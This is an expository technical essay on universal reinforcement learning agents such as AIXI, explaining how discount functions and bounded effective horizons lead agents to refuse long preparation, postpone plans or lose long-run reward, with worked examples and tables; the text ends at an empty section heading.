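# What a universal agent loses when its effective horizon is bounded

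## AIXI, discounting and the effective horizon

A universal agent is an idealised decision-maker meant to do well in every environment that a computer program could generate. The idea comes from reinforcement learning theory, which studies agents that receive a numerical reward after each action and must learn by trial and error which actions earn more. Much of that theory assumes that the environment has a manageable number of states and that no mistake is final. Universal agents are defined without either assumption. The standard example is AIXI. Hutter (2000) constructed it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* by combining decision theory, which works out the best action in a known environment, with Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction, which gives a probability to every possible continuation of a sequence.

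No real computer can run AIXI, because its definition requires summing over infinitely many programs, some of which never halt. It serves as a limiting case that describes precisely what an agent would do with unlimited computation. Someone must still choose how far into the future reward counts, and Hutter called this choice the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Two agents with identical beliefs but different horizons can behave quite differently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists a time horizon or discounting scheme as one of AIXI's three core assumptions, along with a computable environment and Solomonoff's prior.

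### The agent loop and AIXI's rule

At each step t, the agent chooses an action a_t and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to the next action, and an environment ν gives the probability of each next percept for every history and action. Both may depend on the whole past. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had in mind an agent that receives something like video images, so hardly any percept occurs twice and the agent cannot simply tabulate what worked last time.

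An agent that knew its environment would only have to calculate. AIXI does not know it, and so it plans against an average of all the candidates. This average is the mixture ξ, which Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, defines for any countable class of environments:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(percepts | actions)

The weight w_ν is the agent's prior belief in environment ν. For AIXI, the class contains every computable environment, and w_ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) update the weight after each percept by multiplying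 it by the probability ν assigned to that percept and dividing by the probability the mixture assigned to it. If two environments have equal weights and assign the next percept probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their weights after the update are in the ratio nine to one.

To choose an action, AIXI looks at each one in turn and imagines every percept that might follow, with the probabilities that ξ supplies. After each imagined percept it supposes that it will again take the best available action, imagines the next percepts, and carries on in this way to the end of its plan. It adds up the rewards along every branch, averages over percepts, and takes the first action of the best plan. Because the rule alternates between an expectation and a maximum, it goes by the name expectimax. With h for the history so far and weights γ_k on the rewards, the formula is:

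a_t = arg max_(a_t) Σ_(e_t) max_(a_(t+1)) Σ_(e_(t+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) · ξ(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m)

Here m is the last step of the plan, and with suitable weights one can let m go to infinity. Each maximum stands to the right of the earlier sums because the agent will already have seen those percepts when it makes the later choice. The plan therefore takes account of what the agent would learn along the way. AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. It tries something unfamiliar when the information looks likely to bring more reward than the agent gives up to get it, counting only reward that still has weight under γ_k.

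According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under this prior. An agent built for a particular environment can easily do better there. Which agent is optimal also depends on how the rewards are weighted.

### Discounted value and the effective horizon

The weights are there for a technical reason to begin with. Over an unlimited future, an agent that earns 0.1 at every step and an agent that earns 0.9 at every step both collect an infinite total, and a plain sum cannot rank them. A discount function repairs this. It assigns to each step t a weight γ_t that is never negative, in such a way that all the weights together have a finite sum. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes Γ_t for the sum of the weights from step t onward:

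Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) + …

The value of a policy at step t is its expected discounted future reward divided by this remaining weight:

V_t = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + …]

The division scales every policy's total by the same factor, so it does not change which policy is best. It makes value a weighted average of future rewards, which always lies between 0 and 1. Hutter points out that without it, the value of every policy in every environment would fall to zero as the agent aged, only because the remaining weight runs out.

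The effective horizon measures how much of the future this average really covers. For a small tolerance ε it is

H_t(ε) = the smallest k for which Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t ≤ ε.

The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the number of steps after which all later reward carries at most a share ε of the discount weight. Since no reward exceeds 1, what happens after those steps can change the value by at most ε, so a plan that stops there loses at most ε.

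Geometric discounting, by far the most common kind, sets γ_t = γ^t for a constant γ below 1. The remaining weight Γ_t is γ^t/(1 − γ), so the ratio Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t is γ^k, and the horizon is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. This horizon doesn't depend on the agent's age t. With γ = 0.99, rewards from 459 steps ahead onward carry at most 1% of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.9, that point comes after 44 steps.

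### Three kinds of bounded horizon

Under Leike's definition, an effective horizon is bounded if, for every tolerance ε, H_t(ε) stays below some fixed number of steps at every age t. The term "bounded horizon" is also used more loosely for three arrangements that lead to different behaviour.

One discounting scheme gives the agent a fixed lifetime, weighting all rewards equally up to a final step m and ignoring any that come later. The agent's horizon shortens as it approaches m. If m is 1,000, the horizon for ε = 1% is 990 steps at the start, 99 steps at step 901, and a single step at the end. Because the final step is fixed, the agent never revises a plan merely because time has passed. However, the scheme requires someone to know m. Hutter observes that this is often impossible, because how long people are willing to run a system depends on how well it performs.

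The agent can also use a window that moves with it, counting the next h rewards at every step and ignoring the rest. Game-playing programs do roughly this when they search a set number of moves ahead. The window never shrinks and needs no end date, but it can make an agent abandon its own plans. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give an example in *Time Consistent Discounting* with a window of two steps. The agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 now, 2/3 one step later, 3/4 a step after that, and so on. At the first step it sees the 1/2 and the 2/3, so it plans to wait one step and take the 2/3. At the second step it also sees the 3/4, so it waits again, and in this environment it keeps waiting forever.

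With a moving window of length 2, the agent gives the first four rewards the weights 1, 1, 0, 0 at step 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0 at step 2. The third reward's weight rises from 0 to 1 even if the agent has learned nothing new about the environment. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment if and only if the weights it uses at each age are proportional, from that age on, to the weights it started with. The definition of H_t(ε) above assumes a single discount function tied to dates, which guarantees this consistency. A moving window changes the discount function at every step, so the definition does not cover it, even though the window plainly reaches h steps.

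The remaining arrangement is the constant geometric horizon. It also moves with the agent, so at any age a reward k steps ahead has weight γ^k relative to a reward now. Yet it causes no change of mind, because the ratio between the weights of two given dates stays the same as they approach. In the cash-in example with γ = 0.9, waiting for the 3/4 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.61, at the first step. Cashing in at once is worth 0.5, taking the 2/3 is worth 0.6, and waiting for the 4/5 is worth about 0.58. So the agent plans to cash in at the third step, and does so when that step arrives. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that geometric discounting is the only scheme that weights rewards by delay alone and stays consistent, and Lattimore and Hutter recover his result from their theorem. This is a large part of why geometric discounting dominates.

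Geometric discounting reduces the weight of future rewards gradually, whereas a window or a lifetime cuts them off sharply. An agent with γ = 0.99 still gives some weight to rewards after step 459. If a sacrifice now would raise the reward from zero to full at every step from 459 steps ahead onward, the discounted gain would be 0.99 units, so the agent would give up almost one step's full reward for it, but no more. Distant rewards can also decide a choice when the nearer rewards are exactly equal. "Bounded" here means that the far future has a small but nonzero weight, which can be treated as zero for many purposes.

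Recent theory still relies on bounded effective horizons. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) studies a universal agent that learns the value of its actions without first building a model of the environment. The paper extends its results from geometric discounting to consistent discount functions that decay faster than a geometric sequence. For these functions, the effective horizon at any fixed tolerance has an upper limit across all ages.

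### Horizons that grow with age

Hutter was never satisfied with a constant γ. In the 2003 paper he grants that geometric weights are natural if the agent survives each step with probability γ, because γ is then exactly the right discount for future reward. As a general solution, however, they only move the arbitrary choice to γ. "Every damping introduces a time scale," Hutter writes, and for geometric weights the scale is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 steps for γ = 0.9. The idea of a universal agent gives no reason to prefer 100 steps to 10 or to ten million. Pushing γ towards 1 brings back the difficulties of an infinite undiscounted future.

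The complaint is sound for a universal agent, which should work both in a world where chemistry takes microseconds and in one where harvests take a year. It is weaker for a system with a known job, because the designer can look up how long the job takes.

Power discounting lets the effective horizon grow as the agent ages, because its weights fall only as t^(−β) for some β above 1. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses a similar sequence that is easy to sum, γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)). Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the sum from step t onward is Γ_t = 1/t. After m more steps, a fraction t/(t+m) of that weight remains. Half the weight therefore lies within the next t steps, and 99% within the next 99t. An agent at step 1,000 places half its weight on the next 1,000 steps, and its effective horizon for ε = 1% is 99,000 steps.

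Hutter's 2006 paper sets several discounts side by side. His formulas give the following numbers of steps containing half of the remaining weight:

| Discount | Weight of step t | At age 100 | At age 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 20,000 | 1 up to m, then 0 | 9,951 | 5,001 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99^t | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t+1)) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Power, β = 1.5 | t^(−1.5) | about 300 | about 30,000 |
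| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

Power discounts assign weights to fixed dates, which keeps the agent's plans consistent over time. Hutter also considers a moving window that grows in proportion to the agent's age. This would lengthen the horizon in a similar way, but the agent would still change its plans as the window moved. He finds a horizon equal to age somewhat appealing because people aged k seldom plan more than about k years ahead, though this only suggests that the choice is plausible and is hardly evidence for it.

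Power discounting is still somewhat arbitrary because it has a preferred starting point, even though it has no preferred length of time. With quadratic weights, a new agent puts half of its total weight on its first reward, and resetting an old agent's clock would make it nearly as short-sighted again. Starting the clock at a larger number would fix this, but that number would be another time scale that needs justifying.

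Hutter raised a different objection in 2003. He thought a horizon proportional to age might be enough for every practical purpose, but he was uncomfortable building such a limit into a theory of universal intelligence from the outset. He preferred the weights γ_k = 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k, and called them the universal discount. These weights have a finite sum, and their effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

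The reason is that a short program can name a very large number. A typical hundred-digit number takes some 330 bits to write down, but "ten to the hundredth power" takes very few, so that distant step has far more weight than its neighbours. More generally, for any computable function f, however fast it grows, adding a fixed recipe for f to a program that prints t gives a program that prints f(t). The step f(t) therefore weighs at most a constant factor less than the step t. Hutter adds that a trainer who wants a greedier agent can still get one by giving smaller rewards as time goes on, which imitates a steeper discount. Bounded rewards cannot make up for weights that have already fallen too far.

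The drawback is that K is incomputable, so these weights are too. Leike assumes a computable discount function throughout so that discounted sums are also computable, and this assumption excludes the universal discount.

In 2000, Hutter had raised a more basic difficulty with very long horizons. The mixture ξ comes to predict as well as the true distribution, but Hutter could guarantee this only for stretches of the future that are short compared with the agent's age. An agent that plans a million steps ahead after a thousand steps of experience relies on forecasts without that guarantee. Hutter suggested that errors in such distant forecasts might act like random noise and have little influence on the present choice. He showed this for environments made of independent episodes but left the general case open.

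Removing the horizon altogether causes problems too. An undiscounted average over infinite time gives no weight to anything the agent does in its first million steps, and an agent with no last step may postpone its reward forever. Other methods that avoid discounting tend to limit the influence of the far future in some other way. Lattimore and Hutter mention one that leaves all preferences about timing to the environment, whose rewards must then shrink in expectation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a version of AIXI without discounting, in which a utility function scores whole histories. It requires this function to be continuous to ensure that a best policy exists. With finitely many possible actions and percepts, continuity also limits the influence of the far future, because for any tolerance there is a step after which nothing that happens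 can change the score by more than that tolerance.

Hutter ended the 2003 discussion undecided about whether the choice of horizon was central to planning in any AI system or just a detail, provided the horizon was simple to describe and very large (he suggested 2^(2^16) steps). The choice clearly does not matter in some problems. An agent that only predicts a sequence, and whose predictions do not affect what comes next, loses nothing by maximizing only the next reward. If the world consists of independent episodes of at most l steps, every horizon of l steps or more leads to the same actions.

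Some people would choose a short horizon on purpose, although the discussion so far treats it as a defect. Money, influence and computing power are mostly useful later, so an agent that gives almost no weight to reward beyond a certain point has almost no reason to gather them for use after that point. Lattimore and Hutter note that the discount function gives whoever controls the agent an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

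## Tasks with long preparation, even in a known environment

AIXI can miss a rewarding task because it has not yet learned how its environment works. It can also turn down a task whose outcome it knows exactly, because the reward would come too late to count. To isolate this effect of the horizon, suppose that the agent knows its environment. Hutter calls this agent AIμ. It follows AIXI's rule but plans with the true environment μ instead of the mixture ξ. It may still face chance events, but it has the right probabilities from the first step. If AIμ turns down a rewarding task, it does so because of the weights on its rewards.

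### The longest setup the agent accepts

Suppose the agent has a job that pays b at every step. It can also stop working, earn nothing for n steps while it prepares something better, and then earn 1, the highest possible reward, at every step from then on. Value is a weighted average of future rewards, so keeping the job has value b. The setup gives up the first n rewards and earns the maximum on all the rest, so its value is the share of the discount weight that remains after n steps. With geometric discounting that share is γ^n, and the agent accepts the setup only if

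γ^n > b, or equivalently n < ln(1/b) / ln(1/γ).

If the job gives a reward of 0.5, an agent with γ = 0.99 accepts a setup of at most 68 steps, and an agent with γ = 0.9 accepts at most 6.

An agent that counts the next h rewards equally gets bh from the job and h − n from the setup, so it accepts the setup when n < h(1 − b). With a window of 100 steps and b = 0.5, it accepts a setup of at most 49 steps. The same formula covers a fixed lifetime if h is the number of steps left. An agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps accepts a setup of up to 499 steps at the start, but only up to 49 when it has 100 steps left.

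For any discount function, the rule is that n must be smaller than H_t(b), the effective horizon with the job's pay as the tolerance. The table gives the longest setup that each agent accepts:

| Discount | b = 0.9 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 43 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 68 | 229 | 458 |
| Window of 100 steps | 9 | 49 | 89 | 98 |
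| Quadratic, age 100 | 11 | 99 | 899 | 9,899 |
| Quadratic, age 10,000 | 1,111 | 9,999 | 89,999 | 989,999 |

The better the present job, the less preparation the agent tolerates. With γ = 0.99 and a job that pays b = 0.9, it will not stop for 11 steps to gain an improvement that lasts forever. Age makes no difference to the geometric agent, and roughly none under the faster-decaying discounts in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, where for each b the agent refuses some setup length at every age. An agent with quadratic weights refuses a 5,000-step setup when young and accepts it later. Leike lists an intermediate case, with weights e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon grows only with the square root of the agent's age. With b = 0.5, that agent accepts up to about 139 steps of setup at age 10,000 and about 1,390 at age one million.

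An agent can be right to refuse a long setup. If an agent with γ = 0.99 really has a 1% chance of shutting down at each step, it has slightly less than an even chance of surviving a 69-step setup, so doubling its reward isn't worth the risk. But if the agent will keep running and its designer chose γ for convenience, refusing means it earns 0.5 per step forever when it could have earned 1, although by its own discounted measure it has lost nothing.

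Splitting the work into stages may get the agent only part of the way. Suppose an 80-step setup has a halfway point after 40 steps, where the agent could stop and earn 0.75 from then on. With γ = 0.99, the first half is just worth doing, because 0.99^40 × 0.75 is about 0.502, slightly more than the 0.5 the agent earns now. The agent then stops halfway, because finishing is worth only 0.99^40, or about 0.67, and it already earns 0.75. If the agent earns nothing during each stage, no way of dividing the work gets it from 0.5 to 1 with more than 68 steps of preparation in total.

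### Why a larger prize cannot help

Offering the agent larger rewards cannot help, because rewards cannot exceed 1 and the setup above already gives 1 at every step forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that what the agent can gain or lose beyond the effective horizon is limited to the share of the discount weight that remains. With γ = 0.99, a plan whose first reward comes 459 steps from now is worth at most 0.01. Even if that plan would lead to a cure for cancer, an agent that can keep receiving 0.02 at every step will not give that up to pursue it.

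A designer who knows about the prize in advance could shrink all the ordinary rewards. This lowers b, so the agent accepts longer setups, but each tenfold cut adds only about 229 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 22 at γ = 0.9. To make the γ = 0.99 agent accept a setup of 10,000 steps, the designer would have to reduce the job's reward to about 2 × 10^(−44). If the agent has a window, shrinking the ordinary rewards can't make it pursue a prize outside that window, because it gives such a prize no weight.

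The argument depends on rewards having a ceiling, because without one, a large enough reward would outweigh any fixed discount. But if rewards grew as fast as the discount weights shrank, the discounted sum would be infinite, and the purpose of discounting was to prevent infinite sums.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested how the discount factor γ affects an approximation of AIμ, using the open-source platform from *AIXIjs* (2017). At every step the agent could take a reward of 4, or pass it up for six consecutive steps to collect 1,000. Each run lasted 200 steps. With γ at 0.4 or below, the agent always took the small reward and finished with 792. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always waited and finished with 33,000. At 0.5 it wavered, probably because its planner samples possible futures instead of computing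 the exact optimum. On these payoffs, an exact planner would switch near γ = 0.4.

Lamont and colleagues also ran an agent with power discounting, using weights t^(−1.01). It took the small reward for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and near the end collected only the large one, for a total of 15,412. They attribute this shift to the growing horizon. A shift toward the large reward fits the theory, but this one came too late. Under those weights, a reward at the sixth step counts about a sixth as much as one at the first, and the large reward is 250 times the small one, so an exact planner would have waited for it from the start. The delay probably comes from the planner or the code.

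### Tools, experiments and successors

These limits are more serious when each step is shorter. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.5, the longest acceptable setup is 68 days if the agent acts once a day and just over a minute if it acts once a second. A designer can therefore extend the horizon in calendar time by making the agent act less often, though it then reacts more slowly.

Building a tool is the simplest example. A workshop that earns 0.5 a day with hand tools could close while it builds a machine, then earn 1 a day afterwards. An agent with γ = 0.99 that acts once a day builds the machine if this takes two months, but not if it takes three.

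A long experiment is harder to justify because it may fail. AIμ knows the chance p of success but not the outcome. If success raises its reward to 1 and failure returns it to its old job with reward b, an experiment of n steps has value γ^n(p + (1 − p)b). With b = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and an even chance of success, the agent accepts an experiment of at most 40 steps. With a one-in-ten chance the limit falls to 9 steps, and if γ is also lowered to 0.9, the agent rejects even a one-step experiment. Research made up of many experiments that each take months and will probably fail is close to the worst case for such an agent.

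Training a successor usually takes only part of the trainer's time. Suppose the agent earns a per step during n steps of training, b per step if it never starts, and 1 per step once the successor is ready, assuming it still receives the reward for the successor's work. It accepts if γ^n > (b − a)/(1 − a). With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, raising a from 0 to 0.25 raises the longest training it accepts from 68 steps to 109. But training at half effort might well take twice as long, so a bounded horizon favours short, concentrated preparation. The agent would accept a course that needs 60 steps full-time but refuse the same course spread over 120 steps part-time.

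In some tasks the agent prepares, but too little. Hutter imagines a worker who gets l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, where only holidays carry reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it is to work for 100 and take 10,000 off. A worker who looks only a few days ahead might keep working two days and taking four off, and would spend two-thirds of its life on holiday when it could have spent nearly all of it that way. Unlimited foresight also fails in this example. If life is long enough, each extra day of work adds more than a day of holiday, so a worker with no last day works forever and never takes its holiday.

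### How a moving window leads to endless postponement

An agent can also accept a plan, keep intending to carry it out, and never do so. The agent with a two-step window did this in Lattimore and Hutter's cash-in example, where waiting raises a single reward from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. A longer window would not have helped, because the reward keeps growing and cashing in at the last visible step always looks best.

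The problem arises because the agent weights all steps inside its window equally. Suppose the agent still sees only two steps but discounts the second by γ = 0.9. At the first step, it compares a reward of 0.5 now with 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 for waiting, so it waits. At the second, it compares 0.667 with 0.675 and waits again. At the third, it compares 0.75 with 0.72 and collects the reward.

Lattimore and Hutter prove a general version of this. They bound what an agent loses by changing its plans, measured with its original weights, by adding up how much the weight on each date changes from one step to the next. If a program cuts off a geometric discount at a great depth, each step adds only a tiny weight for a new date, so the total loss is small. Rounding errors also do little harm because they change the weights only slightly. In a window with equal weights, a new date's weight jumps from 0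 to 1 at every step, so the bound doesn't guarantee a small loss.

The permanent improvements discussed earlier do not cause postponement. A window agent that starts such a setup d steps late loses d(1 − b), so it begins at once or never. An agent postpones only if the reward improves with waiting or the sacrifice looks more acceptable from a distance. Lamont and colleagues produced an example with hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience in psychology and economics. A reward d steps ahead gets weight 1/(1 + κd), where d is always counted from the agent's current step, as it is for a window. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start the six-step wait. It never started, and finished with 792. The exact value of κ means little, because agents with larger κ waited for the big reward, although a larger κ should make an agent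 less patient.

A moving window also causes trouble when preparation has a deadline. Suppose an agent's window covers ten steps, and a crop yields a reward at step 30 only if the agent sows at step 5. At step 5, the harvest is far outside the window. It enters the window at step 21, when it is too late to sow.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, a 2015 paper on agents that plan over many steps, attributes these reversals to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

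The paper avoids the problem by giving its agent a fixed lifetime. An agent could also avoid it by correctly predicting its own future choices. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights on the rewards.

One of their examples shows how much an agent can gain by correctly predicting its own later choice. The agent can take 4 at once, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it chooses at the second step between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. (Dividing all the rewards by four would bring them into the range from 0 to 1 without changing any choice.) At the first step, its weights on the three dates are 2, 1 and 2. Taking the 4 is then worth 8, while the sequence 1, 1, 3 is worth 9, so a naive agent continues. At the second step, its weights on the remaining two dates are 3 and 1. The immediate 3 is now worth 9 and 1 followed by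 3 is worth 6, so it takes the 3. The resulting sequence is worth 5 by the first step's weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at the first step, which is worth 8 by the same weights.

The same method stops the endless waiting of the agent with the two-step window. If that agent expects to collect at the next step, it waits, because the larger reward falls within the window. If it expects to wait at the next step, it collects now, because any later reward falls outside the window. There are therefore two stable policies. One collects at odd steps and earns 1/2 from the start, and the other collects at even steps and earns 2/3. The theory doesn't determine which policy the successive players will follow, and the agent must know all its future weights to compute either one. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent discounts from the start.

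### What a short horizon leaves intact

Many useful tasks need little foresight. Sequence prediction needs only one step, because a guess affects neither the next symbol nor what the agent learns. In Hutter's version, with two possible symbols and a reward for each correct guess, the agent can work out the true symbol from its reward whether it was right or wrong. Hutter says the same of classification, where the agent assigns labels to examples.

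In a finite game, an agent needs a horizon about as long as the game. Hutter considers a game of n rounds in which the agent learns only at the end whether it has won. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that looks at least n rounds ahead also plays perfectly. In the 2006 paper, Hutter says five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. An agent that maximises only the next reward plays chess very badly, even if it also earns reward for capturing pieces. Chess programs can use a shorter search because they estimate how good the position is at the last move they examine. They also rarely suffer from endless postponement, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest this is presumably because few games reward waiting in the way their example does.

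In games, the effect of geometric discounting depends on when the reward arrives. If every game lasts exactly n rounds and gives reward only at the end, the discount shrinks all outcomes by the same factor, so even an agent with γ = 0.9 plays perfectly if it computes exactly. If a win is rewarded as soon as it happens, the agent may prefer a faster but riskier win. Within a single game, it values an even chance of winning now at 0.5 and a certain win ten steps later at only about 0.35.

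A short-sighted agent can do many tasks with frequent feedback. A thermostat-like controller, for example, loses little or nothing if every action shows its full effect within a few steps. But frequent feedback is not always enough. In Hutter's counterexample, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options, each with a fixed cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and sees the cost of its choice at once. Suppose the first option costs 2. The other has an expected cost of 2.5, so an agent that looks one step ahead sticks with the first forever, even though the other might cost only 1. The agent knows the exact probabilities and gets feedback at every step, but its choice also determines what it will know later.

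This case requires little foresight. Trying the other option loses an extra 0.5 on average and has a one-in-four chance of avoiding a loss of 1 at every later step. The test is worthwhile for an agent that weights four steps equally, or for a geometric agent with γ above 2/3. The agent's choice depends on whether all the consequences of an action, including what the agent learns from it, arrive while they still carry enough weight. For example, a controller that receives a reward every second can still fail to order a spare part that takes a month to arrive.

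## Measuring the loss by long-run reward

An agent with γ = 0.99 loses nothing by its own discounted measure when it keeps a job that pays 0.5 and turns down a 69-step setup that would raise its reward to 1. The refusal counts as a loss only under a measure that leaves out the agent's discounting.

### Average reward and regret

The simplest such measure is the average reward over the first m steps:

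U_m = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m)/m.

If U_m settles down as m grows, its limit is the long-run average reward. Regret compares totals instead. For a policy π in an environment μ, Leike defines it as

R_m(π, μ) = max_(π′) E_(π′)[r_1 + … + r_m] − E_π[r_1 + … + r_m],

which is the undiscounted reward that π loses over m steps compared with the best policy for exactly those m steps. The best policy can change with m. Over 138 steps or fewer, nothing beats keeping the job, so the agent that refuses the setup has no regret yet. After that its regret is m/2 − 69 and grows by half a unit at every step. Over 100,000 steps the agent earns 50,000 units when it could have earned 99,931, so it forgoes 49,931.

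Linear regret grows in proportion to m, so the agent falls short by a fixed amount per step forever. If regret is sublinear, R_m/m tends to zero and the agent's average reward approaches the best achievable.

The long-run average does not always exist. If an agent receives one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0 and so on, its running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Regret is still well defined at every m.

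### When average reward and discounted value agree

In his 2006 paper, Hutter compared average reward with discounted value for arbitrary sequences of rewards between 0 and 1. He required only that the discount weights have a finite sum and never increase. His main theorem is that, in every environment, if the average reward U_m over the first m steps converges as m grows, and the discounted value V_k from step k onward converges as k grows, the two limits are equal. The limits can differ if the weights go up and down. For example, a discount that ignores every odd step gives a value of 0 to an agent that receives 1 on odd steps and 0 on even ones, although its average reward is 1/2.

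Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the horizon grows. Hutter measures the horizon here with what he calls the quasi-horizon, Γ_k/γ_k, which is the remaining weight divided by the current weight. This ratio is 1/(1 − γ) for geometric discounting and k + 1 for quadratic discounting.

- If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to k, then whenever the average reward converges, the discounted value converges to the same number.
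- If the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to k, then whenever the discounted value converges, the average reward converges to the same number.

Neither condition can be weakened. For every non-increasing discount that violates one of them, Hutter constructs a reward sequence for which the first limit exists and the second does not. Power discounts satisfy both conditions, so under them one limit exists if and only if the other does.

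A bounded horizon satisfies only the second condition. Suppose the rewards come in runs of increasing length: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average reward tends to 1/2. Under quadratic weights the discounted value does too, because the growing horizon covers more and more runs. With γ = 0.99, the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon, so the discounted value is close to 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long run of 0s.

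Hutter's proof shows that if every average from some step on lies within ε of the limit, then V_k lies within (1 + 2kγ_k/Γ_k)ε of it. This margin never exceeds 3ε for quadratic weights, but for geometric weights with γ = 0.99 it reaches 201ε at step 10,000 and keeps growing.

By the second result, if an agent's discounted value converges to some number, its average reward converges to the same number. This doesn't help an agent with a bounded horizon choose well, because the theorems compare two measurements of a single reward sequence, and the agent has to choose between sequences. Both limits are 0.5 if it keeps the job and 1 if it completes the setup. But at step 1 the setup's discounted value is 0.99^69, or about 0.4998, just under the job's 0.5, so the agent keeps the job. It makes the same choice at every later step and never reaches the point where the value would be 1.

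An agent with quadratic weights does start the setup eventually. From step 70 it would rather start immediately than keep the job forever, but until step 167 it does even better by working a little longer first. It starts at step 167, and its regret over 100,000 steps is 83 units.

### Why no single discount factor is enough

Raising γ enough eliminates any one of these refusals. For the 69-step setup, γ = 0.990005 is enough. In 1962, David Blackwell proved a more general result for finite Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are environments with finitely many states and actions where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In every finite MDP, some policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, and it also earns the highest possible average reward.

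*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives a proof that the optimal policies stop changing once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. The discounted value of a policy that assigns one action to each state solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many policies and states, there is a largest crossing point below 1. Above it, no two policies change order in any state, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

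Below that point, more patience does not always bring the agent closer to the right policy. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent can take a reward of 1 immediately, or 0 now, 6 at the next step and −8 at the one after. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. A very impatient agent and a patient one both take the 1, while an agent in between chooses the second option and receives a total of −2.

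The sufficient discount factor depends on the environment, and no single factor below 1 is sufficient for all of them. An n-step setup with a job that yields b per step is a finite MDP with n + 1 states, which makes it one of the simplest environments a universal agent has to handle. The agent accepts the setup only if γ is above b^(1/n). For b = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.9993 at 1,000 steps and 0.9999993 at a million. The threshold is always below 1, as Blackwell's theorem requires, but it approaches 1 as n grows, so an agent with any fixed γ below 1 refuses a long enough setup. It can lose nearly all the available long-run reward by refusing. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose job yields 0.01 per step turns down a 459-step setup and forgoes 0.99 units per step forever.

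A short setup can also call for a long horizon if it usually fails. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of lucky transitions to show how high the threshold can go. In a simple version, an agent earns 0.5 per step and can give up one step's reward to start a series of ten coin flips. It keeps earning 0.5 during the flips, but any tail sends it back to the start. Ten heads in a row bring a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds, so its long-run average reward is 1. Trying is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.999, although the environment has just eleven states. With twenty flips and 21 states, γ must exceed about 0.999999. At γ = 0.99, the agent will not attempt a series of more than six flips.

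The number of states therefore does not limit the required horizon unless the precision of the rewards and probabilities is also limited. Much better guarantees exist for games without chance. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result that a quasi-horizon of 8Wn³ steps is enough to secure the best average reward in deterministic games with n states and whole-number rewards of size at most W. For the 69-step setup (70 states, with rewards rescaled to 0, 1 and 2), this guarantee is about 5.5 million steps, though slightly more than 100 are enough.

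A weaker form of Blackwell's result holds when the agent cannot see the state. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille prove in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* that for every tolerance ε, some strategy is within ε of optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. With infinitely many states, the result can fail entirely. In the cash-in example, where a single reward grows with waiting, an agent with γ = 0.9 collects at step 3 and one with γ = 0.999 at step 31. The collection step grows without bound as γ approaches 1, and in the limit the agent never collects.

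### Regret when the agent can recover from mistakes

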